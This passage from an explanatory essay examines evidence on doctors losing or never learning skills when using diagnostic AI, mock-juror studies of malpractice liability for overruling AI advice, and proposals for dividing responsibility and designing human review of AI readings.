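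If the doctors did lose skill, trials of the software may have overstated its benefit. In the last two rows of the table, detection was three percentage points higher with AI than without it, but no higher than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated the benefit in the same way, if doctors in the comparison groups had got worse through using AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She considers the suggestion hard to support until somebody checks whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

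### Loss of skill, or different patients?

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free appointments for patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. These examinations partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors weren't necessarily busier, but the patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The statistical adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else. The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, so we can't tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

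The results with the software on also point to a change in patients or working conditions. In an earlier trial, this software raised detection by about a fifth. The same gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28% to 34%, but they reached only 25% with the software on. If they had merely got used to waiting for its marks, they should have done badly on days without it and well on days with it. A more general loss of attention could explain both results, but so could a different mix of patients.

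Most of the drop came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them examined by the women. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a lower one in the next by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the larger drops at the centres that started with the highest rates.

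Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. But a rapid loss due to AI would then be surprising too, especially since the analysed data include only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor. A change of habit seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when they had AI, and a doctor who has started to search less actively could presumably go back to searching more actively.

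A longer study found that doctors' detection without AI didn't fall after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI improved among doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients and stayed about the same among the others. Three years is a much better test of lasting harm than three months, but the study covered only one centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

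The Polish result is therefore a reason to test for loss of skill, but only weak evidence that it has happened. The researchers later called their work "hypothesis-generating". They want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

### Skills that a trainee never learns

Neither study included beginners, who could be at greater risk. Experienced doctors may get worse at a skill they stop practising, but trainees who have AI from their first day may never learn it, which Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls "never-skilling". Wu argues that radiologists learn by struggling with difficult cases, making mistakes and finding out why they were wrong, and that AI could remove much of this struggle.

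A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would reveal a loss of skill but not a failure to learn, because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare. A hospital could also overlook this failure for years if the trainee always worked with AI and her results were good. To detect it, researchers would have to train some people with AI and others without it, then test everybody without it. The mammography experiment described earlier, in which wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists most, didn't make this comparison.

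Wu's main proposal is that trainees interpret each image on their own before seeing the AI's assessment. She also thinks they should study cases in which the AI failed and learn what kinds of patients its data came from. AI could also help with teaching by searching thousands of a trainee's past readings for recurring mistakes, which no human supervisor has time to do. These ideas are sensible, but Wu reports no trial of them, and she calls for research on whether AI makes trainees more accurate or less independent.

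Doctors don't need to preserve every skill. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. They think this is safe only if doctors keep the skills they need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular "AI-off" practice.

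Doctors most clearly need unaided skill where the software is weak. In a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that AI helps less with detecting serrated polyps, which can also become cancer, than with detecting adenomas. The Polish detection rates left out most serrated polyps, so the results would not have shown any decline in finding them. A doctor who has come to look for the software's marks instead of polyps could find more adenomas and still miss more serrated polyps.

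Doctors who turn AI off to practise their skills on real patients may miss disease that it would have helped them find. If the pooled trial results are right, doctors using AI in colonoscopy find adenomas in about eight more of every 100 patients than doctors working without it. Radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on stored images, but that is harder in colonoscopy, where part of the skill is handling the camera.

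### What mock jurors thought of overruling AI

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that doctors who overrule AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Its figures come from an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the method. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who were being sued because they had missed something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in the brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest, which Bettelheim identifies as lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. For the brain bleed, the results were:

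| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with information on how often it misses things | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, so the extra blame came entirely from the AI's correct answer. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

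Error rates also matter because a lawsuit over a missed bleed arises only when there was a bleed. Jurors therefore hear about the one time the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, but not about the false alarms she correctly dismissed. In the English chest X-ray trial, a radiologist who dismissed every disputed flag for a collapsed lung would nearly always have been right, but a jury would hear about only one of her few mistakes.

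*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by members of the same team, tested whether radiologists could reduce their legal risk by reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. In the experiment, 282 people read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 75% of participants sided with the patient. When she had first read it without AI and then again with it, 53% did. The difference was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33), although her final answer and the harm were the same. Participants apparently gave her credit for forming her own opinion.

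### Earlier experiments on a chemotherapy dose

The first experiment of this kind, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), was about treatment. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

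Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment, mostly in 2023, and added participants from Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also asked German doctors, because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on independent medical experts.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
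|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give the high dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the high dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

The largest gap is between the top two rows, but it reflects two differences, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from normal practice. The top and bottom rows, in which the doctor gave the standard dose, are closer to the radiology cases. The US public still rated him 1.22 points lower in 2020, and 0.42 points lower in 2023, if the AI had advised something else. Among German doctors the difference was 0.24 points and could easily be due to chance.

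The American pattern has lasted, as Tacconelli and colleagues stress, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Differences between the samples may explain some of the fall, but it does not support Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to accept AI's advice would grow as AI became more common.

These experiments don't show how often doctors would lose real cases, and their reasonableness ratings can't be converted into verdicts. The participants read a short description alone, whereas jurors hear opposing medical experts and then discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims settle without a trial, though lawyers' guesses about what a jury would do influence the settlement. But in both the radiology and chemotherapy studies, members of the American public judged the same decision more harshly when it went against an AI's advice,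 and real jurors may well do the same.

### Following advice she thinks wrong

Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed in 100 patients with stroke symptoms. The radiologist thinks every flag is a false alarm, and she is right about 98 of them. If she overrules every flag, two patients may receive a clot-dissolving drug that makes their bleeding worse, and if they sue, the AI's correct answer will count against her. If she accepts every flag, up to 98 patients may go without the drug, which could have saved part of their brain. They are less likely to sue, because her report agreed with the AI and they may never learn of the mistake. She could therefore reduce her legal risk by accepting flags that she has good reason to reject.

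Often she can take the less drastic step of ordering another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about such "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. It also uses scanner time that other patients need.

A duty to consider the AI's advice would be much less harmful than a duty to follow it. A radiologist who disagreed with the AI could meet the duty to consider, even if she turned out to be wrong, by examining the area it marked, comparing it with the patient's history and recording her reasons. This duty fits the law in both the United States and Germany, where the main legal question is whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the decision. Participants in the first radiology experiment judged more as if doctors had a duty to follow the AI. The double-reading experiment is more encouraging, because it suggests that people take account of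 how a doctor reached her answer if they are told.

### Who else may answer for the mistake

The patient could also blame the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, calls the law on this ambiguous. Traditional rules hold the clinician responsible, and it is hard to prove that the developer was at fault when nobody can reconstruct how a program reached its answer. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI companies, health systems or regulators.

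Contracts can also push responsibility onto doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Many diagnostic programs come with similar conditions, since regulators usually clear them as aids to a clinician. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. There are few precedents in medicine, so a doctor can't know which approach a court would take.

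The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants legislators to decide who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make one side of a contract cover the other's legal losses. In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and publish performance data. Hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular product should, in the AMA's view, be responsible for its harmful errors.

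The last of these proposals is the most convincing, because a hospital that chooses the software, makes its use compulsory and sets the number of cases per hour has more control over the risk than the doctor does. The liability shield is harder to judge. If a program is "intended" to support a doctor's own judgement, a doctor who accepts its answer without thinking isn't using it as intended, so the shield might not cover the most common kind of mistake. If the shield did cover her, it would strengthen the incentive to follow AI. She would be protected when she followed wrong advice, but could still be sued when she overruled correct advice, because the product would not have caused the injury.

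It is also unsettled whether patients have a right to know that AI was used in their diagnosis. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis, as they already must when a different surgeon operates.

### Does a human in charge make the system safe?

Companies, regulators and hospitals often propose human review as the solution to AI's mistakes. Whether this works depends on the resources the reviewer has.

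Doctors need time to check an AI's findings. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people rely too much on automation particularly when they are busy, and that hospitals often buy AI because their staff are busy. Checking the AI's reading of a scan properly can take as long as reading the scan without it, in which case the software saves no time. If a hospital has already raised the number of scans per shift because it expected to save time, doctors will probably check the AI's readings only superficially.

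A doctor also needs information that didn't come from the software. If she reads only an AI's summary of a patient's records, she can't see what it left out. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may be unable to check what data the program used. Language models that echo a doctor's opinion create a similar problem, because their output seems to confirm her diagnosis but adds no evidence.

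A hospital has some control over the other two conditions, doctors' skill and their freedom to disagree with the software. It can test its doctors without AI from time to time. It can also record how often they overrule the software and how often they are right to do so. A doctor who is later sued could then show the jury this record, so that it has more to consider than a single mistake.

Even a reviewer who has all of this may do more harm than good if the software is accurate enough. Suppose she corrects half of a program's mistakes but also changes 3% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 answers and introduces 27 errors, so patients are better off with her. If it is right in 980, she corrects 10 and introduces about 29. Something like this happened in the lung pathology trial described earlier, although the pathologists didn't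 know how accurate the program would be and might have deferred to it more if they had.

The same arithmetic supports keeping the reviewer if the program moves to a hospital with different patients and is right in only 850 of 1,000 cases. She then corrects 75 wrong answers and changes about 26 correct ones to wrong ones. The hospital may not notice the drop in accuracy for months, and until then her review limits the damage. She can also catch problems that accuracy figures from ordinary cases don't capture, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name or a disease too rare to have been in the training data. But AHRQ warns that people watch a reliable system less closely, so a reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks may be slow to notice when mistakes become common.

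Human review is most useful when software is new to a hospital, when its errors are fairly frequent, or when the doctor has important information that the software lacks. Leaving the doctor out is easiest to justify for narrow tasks whose results the hospital can check later, such as measuring a tumour. Wu sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive work that AI does reliably, provided they understand the AI well enough to recognise its failures. Agarwal and colleagues go further by proposing to give some chest X-rays to AI alone, which would hand over part of the diagnosis itself.

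If software read scans without a doctor, somebody would still have to watch for errors and compensate the patients it harmed. A licence that leaves the final decision to a doctor makes no sense when no doctor has seen the scan, so the hospital and the software company would need to agree who pays compensation before the hospital starts using the software.
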